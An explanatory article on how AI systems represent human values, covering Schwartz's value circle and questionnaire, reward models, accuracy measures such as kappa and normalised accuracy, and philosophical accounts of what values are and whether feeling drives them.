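# How accurately AI systems model human values and emotional priorities

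## What does it mean for an AI system to model what people value?

Research on human value modelling studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems represent what matters to people. Some systems label values explicitly, such as a program that reads a letter and tags it "security" or "tradition". Others represent values implicitly, as when a chatbot comes to favour the kind of reply that human raters liked. Social scientists use such models to simulate survey respondents, and developers use them to train assistants whose behaviour people will accept. Whether a model is accurate depends on whether it should match what people say, choose, feel, or conclude after thought, which can differ even for one person.

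A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as security or caring for others. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Philosophers disagree about what values fundamentally are, and this working definition doesn't settle the question. A preference is narrower. It ranks one option over another, and people reveal it by choosing or state it in words. Someone who takes the night train instead of the plane has shown a preference. The value behind it could be care for nature or thrift, but the person may just be afraid of flying, with no value behind the choice.

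Affect is feeling in general, including moods, emotions and the pleasantness of an experience. Valence is how positive or negative a feeling or thought is. Schwartz defines values as beliefs "tied inextricably to emotion", so affect is part of his definition. An emotional priority is how much something a person feels strongly about influences what they want or decide. A value model is any representation a machine uses to describe or predict what people value.

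### Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaire behind them

Many AI studies use Schwartz's list of ten values, which he derived from three needs he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. The table lists the values in circular order, so the last row is adjacent to the first. The right-hand column gives a shortened version of the kind of portrait researchers use to measure each value.

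| Value | What a person who holds it wants | A person of this kind... |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | makes their own decisions |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | looks for adventures |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | takes every chance to have fun |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of others | hopes for admiration |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wants to be rich |
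| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | avoids danger |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | obeys rules even when alone |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | keeps family customs |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | helps those around them |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | wants equal chances for everyone |

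Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible because one action can often serve both, such as when a promotion brings both success and authority. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, Schwartz says that striving for personal success tends to get in the way of helping others who need it. He reports the same pattern of oppositions in samples from 67 nations, although people differed a great deal in how they ranked the values. The circle can also be used to predict opinions. The European Social Survey of 2002–3 asked more than 35,000 respondents whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was associated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with conformity and tradition, which are next to each other on the circle.

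The choice of ten values is partly a convention, and a later version of the theory has 19. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats the circle of values as a continuum that researchers may divide as finely as they find useful. A system that mistakes tradition for conformity, a neighboring value, has therefore made a smaller error than one that mistakes it for stimulation, which is on the opposite side of the circle.

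Researchers usually score these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents the 21-item version, which the European Social Survey has included since 2002. Respondents hear short descriptions of people and rate, on a six-point scale, how much each person is like them. For example, they rate how much they resemble a person who wants money and expensive things instead of rating the word "power". Schwartz reasoned that people can recognise their values in someone else even if they have never put them into abstract terms.

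To score the responses, the researcher reverses the scale so that 6 means "very much like me", averages the ratings of the two portraits for each value (three for universalism), and then subtracts the respondent's average over all 21 portraits. The last step, called centring, shows how important a value is to a respondent relative to their other values. For example, two respondents might both average 5.5 on the benevolence portraits. If one averages 4.2 overall and the other, who agrees with nearly everything, averages 5.3, their centred benevolence scores are +1.3 and +0.2. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people because attitudes and behaviour depend on the relative importance of competing values.

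The PVQ-21 is imprecise because it uses only two portraits per value. Schwartz reports an average alpha of .57 across the ten values, where 1 would mean that responses to the portraits for one value correlate perfectly. The revised version, with 57 items, reaches .77. The PVQ-21's imprecision carries over to studies that treat its scores as a person's true values.

### Three forms of value model

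The easiest kind of value model to understand is a description of the person, such as a sentence ("she puts her family first") or ten centred scores from the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The person described can read it and object.

An AI system can predict a person's choices or answers without containing any statement of what that person values. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its survey answers with the person's own. The model may predict that someone favours more spending on schools without representing anything that a psychologist would call a value.

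The remaining form, the reward model, is used to train AI systems. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of writing to predict text by assigning probabilities to what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer as an assistant. In one common method, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons so that it gives higher scores to the answers raters picked, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. If raters pick the warmer of two replies in 70 comparisons out of 100, the reward model will tend to score warmer replies higher. The comparisons record preferences between pieces of text, which may not reflect what the raters value across situations.

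All three forms concern values that a system attributes to people. The text a language model produces also expresses values, and the two are easy to confuse because researchers use the same vocabulary, and sometimes the same questionnaire, for both. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution by asking models to name the Schwartz value that a short text expressed. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) measured expression by giving models the 57-item PVQ and asking how much each portrait was "like you". A system could strongly favour benevolence in its own answers and still recognise correctly that a particular person cares most about power.

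The value a text expresses can also differ from the values of the people who agree with it. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took texts from two datasets in which people or AI systems had labelled each item with a value. They asked participants how similar each text was to their own thoughts, then compared those ratings with the participants' PVQ-21 scores. By this measure, only 5% of the sampled items from one dataset and 10% from the other matched their labels. The labels could still be correct descriptions of the texts, since a sentence praising obedience expresses conformity even if the people who agree with it don't score high on conformity. But a system trained on such labels learns to identify the values expressed in a text, and it may misjudge the values of the people who write or endorse that text.

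### One person, four things to match

In an invented example, an engineer named Ruth says that family matters most to her. She then accepts a job 600 kilometres from her parents and sister, and feels guilty about it for months. A year later, after thinking it through, she endorses the move because the work suits her and the salary pays for her father's care.

A system that builds its description from what Ruth says will put benevolence at the top of her profile. The profile will look accurate to a researcher who checks it against her questionnaire. Someone who uses it to forecast her decision about the job may well predict that she stays.

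Suppose a system has learned from the careers of thousands of engineers and correctly predicts that Ruth will go. Someone might infer from this that she values achievement more than her family. Ruth would reasonably object, because the salary pays for her father's care, so the same choice could come from ambition, devotion or both.

A system that reads Ruth's Sunday messages could detect her guilt accurately, but it would go wrong if it took the guilt to mean she had made the wrong decision and advised her to go home. Ruth feels strongly about being near her family, yet other considerations outweighed that closeness in this decision. Emotional priority needs its own definition because the strength of a feeling differs from the weight it carries in a decision. A system that predicts Ruth's settled judgement a year later might miss the guilt altogether, and would be little use to a friend who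 wants to know how she will feel in the first winter.

A reward model could miss all four. Suppose Ruth compares two chatbot replies late one evening and picks the soothing one over the blunt one. The resulting scores may predict her next pick very well but contain almost no information about the job, the family or the guilt.

Each of these systems could get a perfect score on a test of only what it matches. Philosophical accounts of value differ on which match should count. Several could count at once, since Ruth can say that family matters most without committing herself to living nearby no matter what she would have to give up.

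### How researchers score a match

The simplest measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which a system's first answer matches the reference answer. Chetvergov and colleagues had 20 language models name the Schwartz value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 per value, and found a top-1 accuracy of 0.683. Accuracy rose to 0.892 when the correct label could be any of a model's first three guesses. Top-1 accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but half of the mistakes in this study fell on a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle, about twice the share expected from the models' general labelling habits. The score also depends on the reference labels, which in this study came from two other AI models. Two people then labelled every text independently. At least one of them chose the reference label for 95% of the texts, but both did so for only 61%.

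Rank correlation is suited to comparing whole orderings of values, and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a person ranks five values in the order benevolence, security, self-direction, achievement, power. A model that swaps security with self-direction, and achievement with power, gets four of the five positions wrong, yet its Spearman rank correlation is 0.8 because no value moves more than one place. A model that only swaps benevolence with power gets three positions right but scores −0.6. The second error is plainly worse for modeling priorities, but a count of correct positions would give the second model the higher score.

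Two people who label texts at random will still agree now and then. Kappa corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people who labelled each Russian text chose the same value 62.4% of the time. With ten labels in roughly equal use, chance agreement is about 10%, so kappa is (0.624 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about .58, as Chetvergov and colleagues report. With only two equally common labels, the same 62.4% would have given a kappa of about .25.

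People also sometimes change their answers when asked the same questions again. Test–retest reliability is how closely the two sets of answers agree. Park and colleagues asked their participants 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and repeated them two weeks later. Participants' second answers matched their first 81% of the time on average, while the simulations matched the first answers 69% of the time. Normalised accuracy divides the model's agreement with a person by that person's agreement with themselves, which here gives 69 / 81, or about 0.85.

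A later version of the study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model. The interview alone still gave about 69% agreement, and adding each person's other survey answers raised it to 73%. In that comparison, people matched their own answers 80% of the time, so the model's agreement was about 0.91 of theirs.

The figure of 0.85 is easier to interpret alongside two lower baselines. Random guessing would have got about 27% of the survey questions right, which is a normalised accuracy of 0.33. In the original study, simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71.

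Normalised accuracy can exceed 1.0. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying "yes" 80% of the time. Any two of their answers agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always outputs "yes" agrees with them 80% of the time. The model's normalised accuracy is 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68), even though it has captured only the person's usual answer.

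## What are human values, such that a model of them could be right or wrong?

Agreement scores compare a model with something people said or did. They can't show whether that was the right comparison, because that depends on what a value is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Most of those papers don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Philosophers and economists have proposed several definitions, and a model that is accurate under one can be wrong under another.

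### Values as patterns of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without referring to what goes on in their heads. He wanted to avoid using utility, the satisfaction that economists had supposed consumers were maximising, as *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006) recounts. If a shopper can afford either five loaves or three loaves and a fish, and she takes the five loaves, she reveals a preference for them. Samuelson asked only for consistency, so she shouldn't take the basket with the fish on another day when she could still have had the five loaves. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proved that the finished theory was logically equivalent to the older one, in which the shopper ranks all the baskets and takes the best she can afford.

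Samuelson was writing about demand for goods. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes the wider claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in what people choose. If values are preferences of this kind, a value model is accurate if it predicts people's choices, including choices not in the data used to build it, and its only possible error is a wrong prediction. Nobody could regularly choose against their own values, because their values would simply be the patterns in their choices.

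Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. Hausman thinks the theory's defenders reasonably wanted economics to be testable, but wrongly concluded that economists mustn't refer to subjective states.

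A defender can answer that Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, which does match what he wanted. But describing his options this way relies on what he believed, so the modeller still needs to know something about his mind. Beck also discusses the argument that a preference can't cause someone's choices if it is only a pattern in them. The defender has a better answer to this, at least for some purposes. A supermarket deciding how much fish to order can use the pattern and ignore the cause, though an assistant advising someone in Romeo's position can't ignore it.

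### What a better-informed self would want

The philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines a second Lonnie with the same body and temperament but full knowledge of his condition. This better-informed Lonnie would want the ill one to want clear fluids instead.

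The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by confronting them with the relevant facts, vividly and more than once, and seeing which desires survive. He called this cognitive psychotherapy. A fear of dogs that began with one childhood bite might fade, while a love of mountains probably wouldn't. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the manifest preferences a person shows in behaviour from the true preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind.

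On these views, a value model has to match what a person would want under conditions that may never arise. A model that reproduces Lonnie's request for milk is therefore wrong about what he values, and contradicting him may be correct. A model can also err by discarding a desire that would survive those conditions. For example, someone who keeps climbing after hearing the accident statistics may understand the risk and still want to climb.

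In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that nothing in a set of preferences determines what counts as full information or which states of mind are clear enough to count, so whoever builds the model has to bring in a view about what is good for people. A developer who disapproves of late nights could then use that view to conclude that well-informed users want to go to bed early. Railton has a good reply in a case like Lonnie's, because Lonnie already wants to feel better and it is a fact that milk won't help. The reply is weaker when the information bears on what to aim for, because facts about monasteries and trading floors don't settle which life a person should want.

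David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a further difficulty with the ideal of full information in the 1990s. To compare two lives fully, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but living one of them may change how the other looks. There may be no single point of view from which someone could appreciate both. A defender can instead correct only the mistakes that matter to the decision at hand. That gives up full information but makes the standard partly testable. A researcher can give people the relevant facts and a night to consider them, then check whether their answers moved towards the model's.

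### Desires a person stands behind

Some unwanted desires persist even when a person is fully informed. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows exactly what the drug does to him. He craves it but also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that he has lost to a force that isn't really his own. Frankfurt introduced this case in 1971 to explain free will. David Lewis later used the same idea of a desire about desires to define valuing something as desiring to desire it.

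Frankfurt contrasts this man with a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The two may take the same doses on the same days. A model based only on their behaviour will describe them identically, so it must be wrong about one of them even if it predicts every dose. To be accurate about both, a model has to represent what people think of their own desires, which usually means asking them.

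Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. For example, a man whose father taught him to be ashamed of wanting to paint may now wish the urge would go away. A model built on Lewis's definition would classify him as not valuing painting, even though his wish may only reflect his father's contempt.

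Frankfurt later answered that a desire belongs to a person when they identify with it wholeheartedly, without an inner conflict that pushes them to reconsider. This helps if the painter is torn, but not much if he has fully absorbed the shame. To explain what is wrong in that case, we have to look at where the shame came from or whether painting deserves it.

### Valuing as belief, feeling and readiness to act

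Samuel Scheffler treats valuing as a combination of attitudes. Someone who values a friendship believes it is worthwhile. They are prone to emotions about it, such as pleasure when it goes well and hurt when the friend betrays them, and they regard those emotions as fitting. They also tend to treat facts about the friendship as reasons to act. Believing something is worthwhile isn't enough to value it, since a person can sincerely think opera is a great art and not mind missing it.

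Valerie Tiberius's account of well-being similarly treats values as fairly stable patterns of emotion, motivation and judgement. A value is fully developed when these support each other, so a person's values can be more or less complete. Someone who has just taken up the cello because it seems worthwhile, but who doesn't yet enjoy practising, is on the way to valuing it.

A model could be right about one component of valuing and wrong about another. A questionnaire score may capture what a person judges important without showing whether they would grieve its loss. A system that detects grief in someone's messages may miss whether they think the grief is warranted. A single number for how much someone values a friendship doesn't show these differences, and to check it, a tester would have to say how the components combine.

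Depression is a hard case for this view. A depressed mother may feel nothing when her daughter comes home and may do very little for her, but it would be strange to conclude that she no longer values her daughter. Scheffler's account can allow for this because it concerns what a person is disposed to feel, and an illness can block a disposition without removing it. But the model's builder must then decide which conditions count as blocking a disposition, which is close to the problem Brandt and Harsanyi had with clear-headedness.

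### Values as what guides attention

Charles Taylor thought that people choose partly by judging their options as noble or base, beautiful or drab, and not only by how strongly they want them. He called this strong evaluation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts from this idea and defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and look for a place quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy reflects something they cherish, so only that criterion belongs to a value.

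Klingefjord and colleagues make this more precise by defining a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, which the person often uses together and regards as part of living well. Three people who all say they value honesty may therefore have different values. One attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand her, and another to whether her words feel true to who she is. A model that labels all three values "honesty" omits the differences that would predict how each person breaks bad news.

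On this account, a model is accurate if it identifies what a person attends to and which of those things matter to that person for their own sake. By that standard, some of what psychologists measure as values doesn't qualify. For example, Edelman and colleagues exclude acquiring wealth as merely instrumental, while Schwartz's questionnaire counts a wish to be rich as a sign that a person values power. A system could predict someone's power score perfectly and still, on this account, be wrong to list power among their values.

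Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the line between intrinsic and instrumental is vague, and they don't try to defend it in full. A more practical concern is that people may not know what they attend to, or may describe what they would like to attend to. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask about choices people have actually made. Someone who offers a slogan such as "Defund the Police" has to describe a meaningful choice of their own and what they noticed while making it. This makes it harder to keep repeating someone else's answer, though an articulate person could still describe a real choice in a flattering way.

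### Values in the options a person considers

All the accounts so far start with a person who already has options in view. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the way people divide up their options is itself part of what they value. Her main example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish home. Masha has openly rejected the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but she still sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week, and she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. If she had asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might have eaten something else.

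Aronowitz borrows the term "state space" from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A state space is the set of distinctions a system uses when it plans, such as the squares of a maze. Aronowitz thinks that for people, these distinctions are part of their values as well as their picture of the world, so an account that located values in the reward alone would be incomplete. She considers Masha ambivalent, because in one sense Masha no longer cares about the dietary rule and in another she still does.

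Aronowitz argues that people's distinctions come from language, culture and personal history as well as from current goals, so nobody could reconstruct them from the goals alone. She is answering the objection that Masha just has an old habit, which reflects what Masha used to value. An engineer who builds a robot to walk through hedge mazes can fix the reward first and then work out which distinctions the robot needs, so those distinctions merely reflect the robot's goals and add no information about them. To show that people get their distinctions differently, Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French speakers who watched videos tended to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, while German speakers did not, in line with how the two languages use verbs of motion.

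The experiment shows that distinctions have sources of their own, but not that they are values. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that tests whether people's past values persist in how they divide up their options now. Her case rests on an argument about advice. Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds, but when he buys windows he thinks only about single or double panes. He knows about the coating, which matters more to birds, but never considers it. Aronowitz says that if he keeps doing this, he only partly cares about birds, whereas on the usual view his values are fine and his planning is faulty. In her reverse case, Zaid starts out indifferent to birds but spends a lot of time making plans with his brother, who knows all about them, and picks up his brother's distinctions by habit. She thinks Zaid has gained some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure readers will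 share the intuition.

Even if her conclusion is wrong, a model that correctly predicts how Hamza would rank every option available to him can still mispredict what he does if it can't predict which options he will think of. Most questionnaires and choice experiments supply the options, so they can't reveal which ones people would think of on their own.

### When there may be nothing to discover

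The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences between gambles could reverse depending on how the researchers asked. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another offers a 10% chance of winning $90, so both are worth $9 on average. Many people who choose the safer bet when offered the pair still set a higher selling price on the riskier one. People seem to give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose, and to start from the size of the prize when they set a price.

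Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, so these methods can give different results without any of them mismeasuring a fixed preference. They thought people were most likely to do this when the options are unfamiliar, when important considerations conflict, or when they have to turn a feeling into a number. It is much less plausible that a father works out whether he cares about his daughter while filling out a researcher's form.

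In *Learning values, or defining them?*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong writes that many proposals assume people have a true set of goals and offer a procedure for finding it. He thinks most of them really use the procedure to define those goals. He illustrates the difference with two questions. The question of whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars has an answer even if nobody ever looks. The second question is who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Maradona scored one of the goals with his hand and the referee allowed it. The relevant facts are already known, so the answer depends on whether "won" means the official result or a win within the rules.

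When a procedure gives odd results, researchers who believe in R will try to make P converge on it, while those who regard P as a definition will ask whether it is a good definition. Armstrong holds that thinking about R is misleading even if R exists, because nobody has defined it well enough to say what converging on it would mean.

On this view, a model can still be right or wrong about how someone will answer under a stated procedure, just as a person who says England won by the official result is wrong, because Argentina did. This holds as long as the researcher says that the model "predicts selling prices" and not that it "knows which bet people prefer". A better model would also predict the reversal, in which a person chooses the safe bet but prices the other one higher. That pattern is a fact about her even if there is no fact about which bet she really prefers. If there is no such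 fact, a model that gives her a single firm ranking is wrong because she doesn't have one.

The choice of procedure depends on what the model is for. An auction house, for example, has good reason to care about prices. But Armstrong's comparison with the football match fits some values better than others. If a woman says that her brother matters to her, rearranges her week when he is ill, misses him when he is away and still endorses this on reflection, the simplest explanation is that she cared about him before anyone measured it. Such agreement between very different procedures is evidence of something like R, at least for that value.

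### Are preferences too thin a target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that AI researchers have mistakenly modelled the preferences instead. They call the usual approach preferentist. Its adherents assume that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people and machines act to satisfy preferences as far as possible, and that an AI system should do the same for its users. The Munich research institute IEAI (2026) describes how developers using this approach infer values from preferences. If people prefer systems that explain their decisions, for example, developers treat explainability as a value to build in, on the assumption that people are better off when they get what they prefer.

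Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it includes only the ranking of one option above another, not the reason for it. The ranking could reflect a tendency to choose, a feeling of liking or a considered judgement. Suppose two people both prefer a blunt reply from a chatbot to a gentle one. One thinks that softening the truth is disrespectful, and the other is in a hurry. A model that has learned only the ranking will treat them alike, and will be wrong about one of them when the choice is between a long honest letter and a short evasive one. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about a person who looks after her health to be there for her children. A model that includes her reason can help predict what may change when the children leave home.

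Preferences may also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who could stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equal. A utility function, which gives every option a number, can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

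One proposed alternative is to model decisions in three stages. First, the person evaluates the options separately by each value. Staying might be better for freedom, for example, and leaving better for security. Next, they try to weigh the values against each other, which may or may not produce a ranking. Finally, they decide, and a person without a ranking may just stay. An observer who sees only that this person stayed will infer that they prefer freedom to security, although they never formed that preference.

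A preferentist can reply that a utility function may take values as its inputs. It could score each option for freedom and for security, then add the scores with suitable weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this is an improvement but object that it still assumes people can always trade one value off against another, and that it gives no reason for the weights. They add that many values aren't simple features that a system can detect in an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do.

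Some decision theorists reply that gaps in people's preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose a man can't rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo. He may agree to swap the Lisbon job for the Oslo one, and then swap that for the same Lisbon job at lower pay, which leaves him worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that he can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Even if gaps are irrational, a model that fills them in is wrong about the people who have them.

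The most persuasive reply is that preferences are easy to collect and developers know how to train systems on them. Edelman and colleagues, who want richer models of value, concede that these are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also warn that writing values down as text doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant told to be helpful still has to work out whether giving a student the answers to a take-home exam would be helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think a single reward score can be adequate for a narrow task in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Their paper is a critical review and research agenda, so it would take experiments to measure how much accuracy a preference model loses outside such tasks.

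### One model, seven verdicts

Edelman and colleagues use compulsive scrolling to show what preference models get wrong. A version of their example also shows how the other accounts differ. In this version, a fictional user named Ines opens a social media app at eleven most nights and watches short clips for an hour, while messages from her friends wait unread in the same app. She says her friends matter far more to her than the clips, and she wishes she didn't feel drawn to them. She feels guilty when she forgets a friend's birthday, and she plans her weekends around her friends. The app's value model predicts her taps very well, and it represents her as valuing clips above contact with friends.

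| Account | Is the description right? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of choice | Yes, at night | She taps the clips when the messages are available |
| Informed desire | Probably not | What she would want if she knew how the hour affects her |
| Endorsed desire | No | She wants the pull of the clips to go away |
| Belief, feeling and readiness to act | Mostly not | She believes in her friendships and feels guilty about neglecting them, but at night she doesn't act on this |
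| Attention in choice | No | Nothing she looks for in the clips is something she cherishes |
| Division of possibilities | Partly | At night she asks "what's on?" and never "who is waiting for an answer?" |
| Constructed preference | Only for one procedure | Tapping at night and planning a weekend give opposite rankings |

Even the first verdict could be wrong. If Ines believes each time that she will watch only one clip, she has never chosen an hour of clips over her friends, and Hausman's point about Romeo applies to her.

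The accounts that agree here would disagree if the story were slightly different. Suppose the friends mock Ines behind her back and she would drop them if she found out. The description is then a more accurate account of what she would want if informed, but what she now endorses is unchanged. Or suppose the clips are of a choir she used to sing in, and she watches closely for how the voices blend. On Klingefjord and colleagues' account, the clips may then express a value, even though she still wishes she watched fewer of them. The app's record of her taps could be the same in every version.

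## Is human reasoning about values driven by feeling?

Scheffler and Tiberius treat emotion as part of valuing, and Schwartz includes it in his definition of a value. They leave open how much feeling drives people's thinking about what matters. The claim that feeling drives this thinking could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is very different.

The idea that feeling drives our reasoning about values can mean three things. Suppose Tomas refuses to sell his late mother's piano. The first claim is that feeling sets our ends. Tomas could learn everything about pianos and prices and still not care what happened to this one, unless he felt something for it or for her. The second is that feeling causes particular judgements. When a buyer rings, a pang of grief makes Tomas judge that selling would be wrong. The third is that reasoning mostly justifies judgements afterwards. Tomas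 tells the buyer that it's a bad time to sell, and believes it, but he had decided before he thought about the market.

Any of these could be true without the others. Love for his mother might give Tomas his aim, while careful thought about what she would have wanted leads him to his judgement. The difference matters to developers who hope to base value models on a theory of emotion, because tracking Tomas's grief from moment to moment is mainly useful if passing feelings change what he judges.

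### Hume's argument that reason alone can't motivate

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason by itself never moves anyone to act. He thought reasoning only works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers matters of fact, especially causes and effects. A merchant who adds up an account learns what he owes, but he acts on the total only because he wants to settle the debt. Learning that a medicine stops a pain motivates only someone who minds the pain. On this view, reasoning can only direct motives a person already has.

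Hume's second argument was about truth. Reason detects truth and falsehood, so it can conflict only with something that represents the world truly or falsely. A passion, he thought, represents nothing. Being angry is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. We can criticise a passion for resting on a false belief, such as the belief that a harmless spider is dangerous, or for leading someone to choose means that won't work, but we can't call the passion itself false. Since moral judgements move people, Hume concluded that they can't come from reason alone.

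Hume held that passion moves people to act, but he thought some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A person who weighs a decision coolly and then acts on it is therefore no counterexample to his view, which makes the view harder to refute and harder to test.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets out a related argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that nobody can learn a new final end, meaning something wanted for its own sake. To correct an end, a person needs a standard to judge it by, but then that standard was the real final end and the corrected one was only a means to it. The argument is persuasive if each person has a single final end. If people have many, they could revise each one in light of the rest, and Petersen's own solution is to blend many simpler values into a complex final one.

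### Kant, Nagel and Korsgaard

Immanuel Kant imagined a man whose ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he'll admit that he could, and Kant thought he knows this because he knows that he ought to. Kant also thought that the man would feel respect for the moral law, but that reason produces this feeling, so it follows from his judgement. A follower of Hume would say instead that the man already cared about justice or dreaded the shame. Both sides expect him to feel something, so finding a feeling wouldn't show which side is right.

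Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that whenever people act intentionally, they in some sense want to do what they do. He denied that this desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, just arise, but people form others because they see reasons to. A woman who is moving to Rome next year has a reason to start learning Italian now, and recognizing that reason may lead her to want to learn. In that case, saying that she wants to learn means only that the reason moved her. A Humean can reply that she must already have wanted her future to go well. Nagel answers that she has the reason whether or not she has that desire today.

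Derek Parfit raised a similar objection using the example of a man who doesn't care about agony he will suffer in the future. If reasons come from desires, this man seems to have no reason to avoid the agony. In *The Primacy of the Passions*, Lenman (2018) defends a Humean view that avoids this conclusion. He thinks value judgements express the desires a person endorses after reflection. When Lenman judges that the indifferent man has a reason to avoid agony, he is expressing his own settled concerns, and the man's indifference doesn't make the judgement wrong.

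Lenman also gives reasoning a large role. His desires conflict, since he wants to order every dish on the menu, stay slim and save money, and he needs reflection to bring some order to them. He says we usually desire particular things because we find them valuable. His claim that value comes from what people, at their best, desire applies only to value in general.

In 1986, Christine Korsgaard challenged how Hume gets from facts about motivation to a conclusion about reason. Hume needs people to be moved by the thought that something is a means to what they want, but sometimes they aren't. Rage or depression, for example, can keep a person from taking medicine that they know will help. This doesn't show that reasoning about means is powerless, only that the person isn't responding to a reason they have. If reasoning could also show that some end was worth pursuing, a person who wasn't moved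 by it might be failing in the same way. So Hume can't rule out such reasons just by pointing to people who aren't moved by them. He first has to show that reasoning reaches no conclusions about ends, though Korsgaard's argument doesn't show that it does.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a feeling. Lenman uses "desire" for any attitude in favour of something. If feeling is defined that broadly, the claim that it sets our ends is nearly trivial, and Nagel could accept much of it. If feeling means affect, such as grief or enjoyment, it is a substantial claim about human psychology, and experiments bear on at least part of it.

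### Valence as a common currency

*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) describes a view gaining ground among cognitive scientists that people make intuitive choices by comparing valence, which is how good or bad each option feels when they imagine it. On this view, someone deciding between a concert and an early night can compare the two, though they have little in common, by imagining each one. They generally take the option that feels better, unless it conflicts with goals they already have.

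Valence also helps people learn what to value. If the concert is better than expected, the brain raises the value it attaches to concerts, and if the concert is dull, the brain lowers it. Because valence influences what gets attention, it can affect choices before a person is aware of it. Carruthers adds that "common scale" might be a better name than "common currency", because largely separate brain networks process good and bad feeling, though people can still trade one off against the other.

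He distinguishes valence, how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion feels, from the emotion's other parts. When a hiker meets a bear, her mind first appraises the bear as dangerous. The appraisal makes her heart race, prepares her legs to run and makes the experience unpleasant. Her urge to run therefore comes from the appraisal, not from the unpleasantness.

Philosophers disagree about what valence is. Some take it to be a kind of command about the experience itself, such as "more of this!" or "less of this!" Carruthers argues that it represents how good or bad something is for the organism. If he is right, a feeling can misrepresent its object, and Hume was wrong to say that passions represent nothing. But the value represented is adaptive value, which shaped these systems in snails as well as in people, so his view gives little support to the hope that guilt tracks moral truth.

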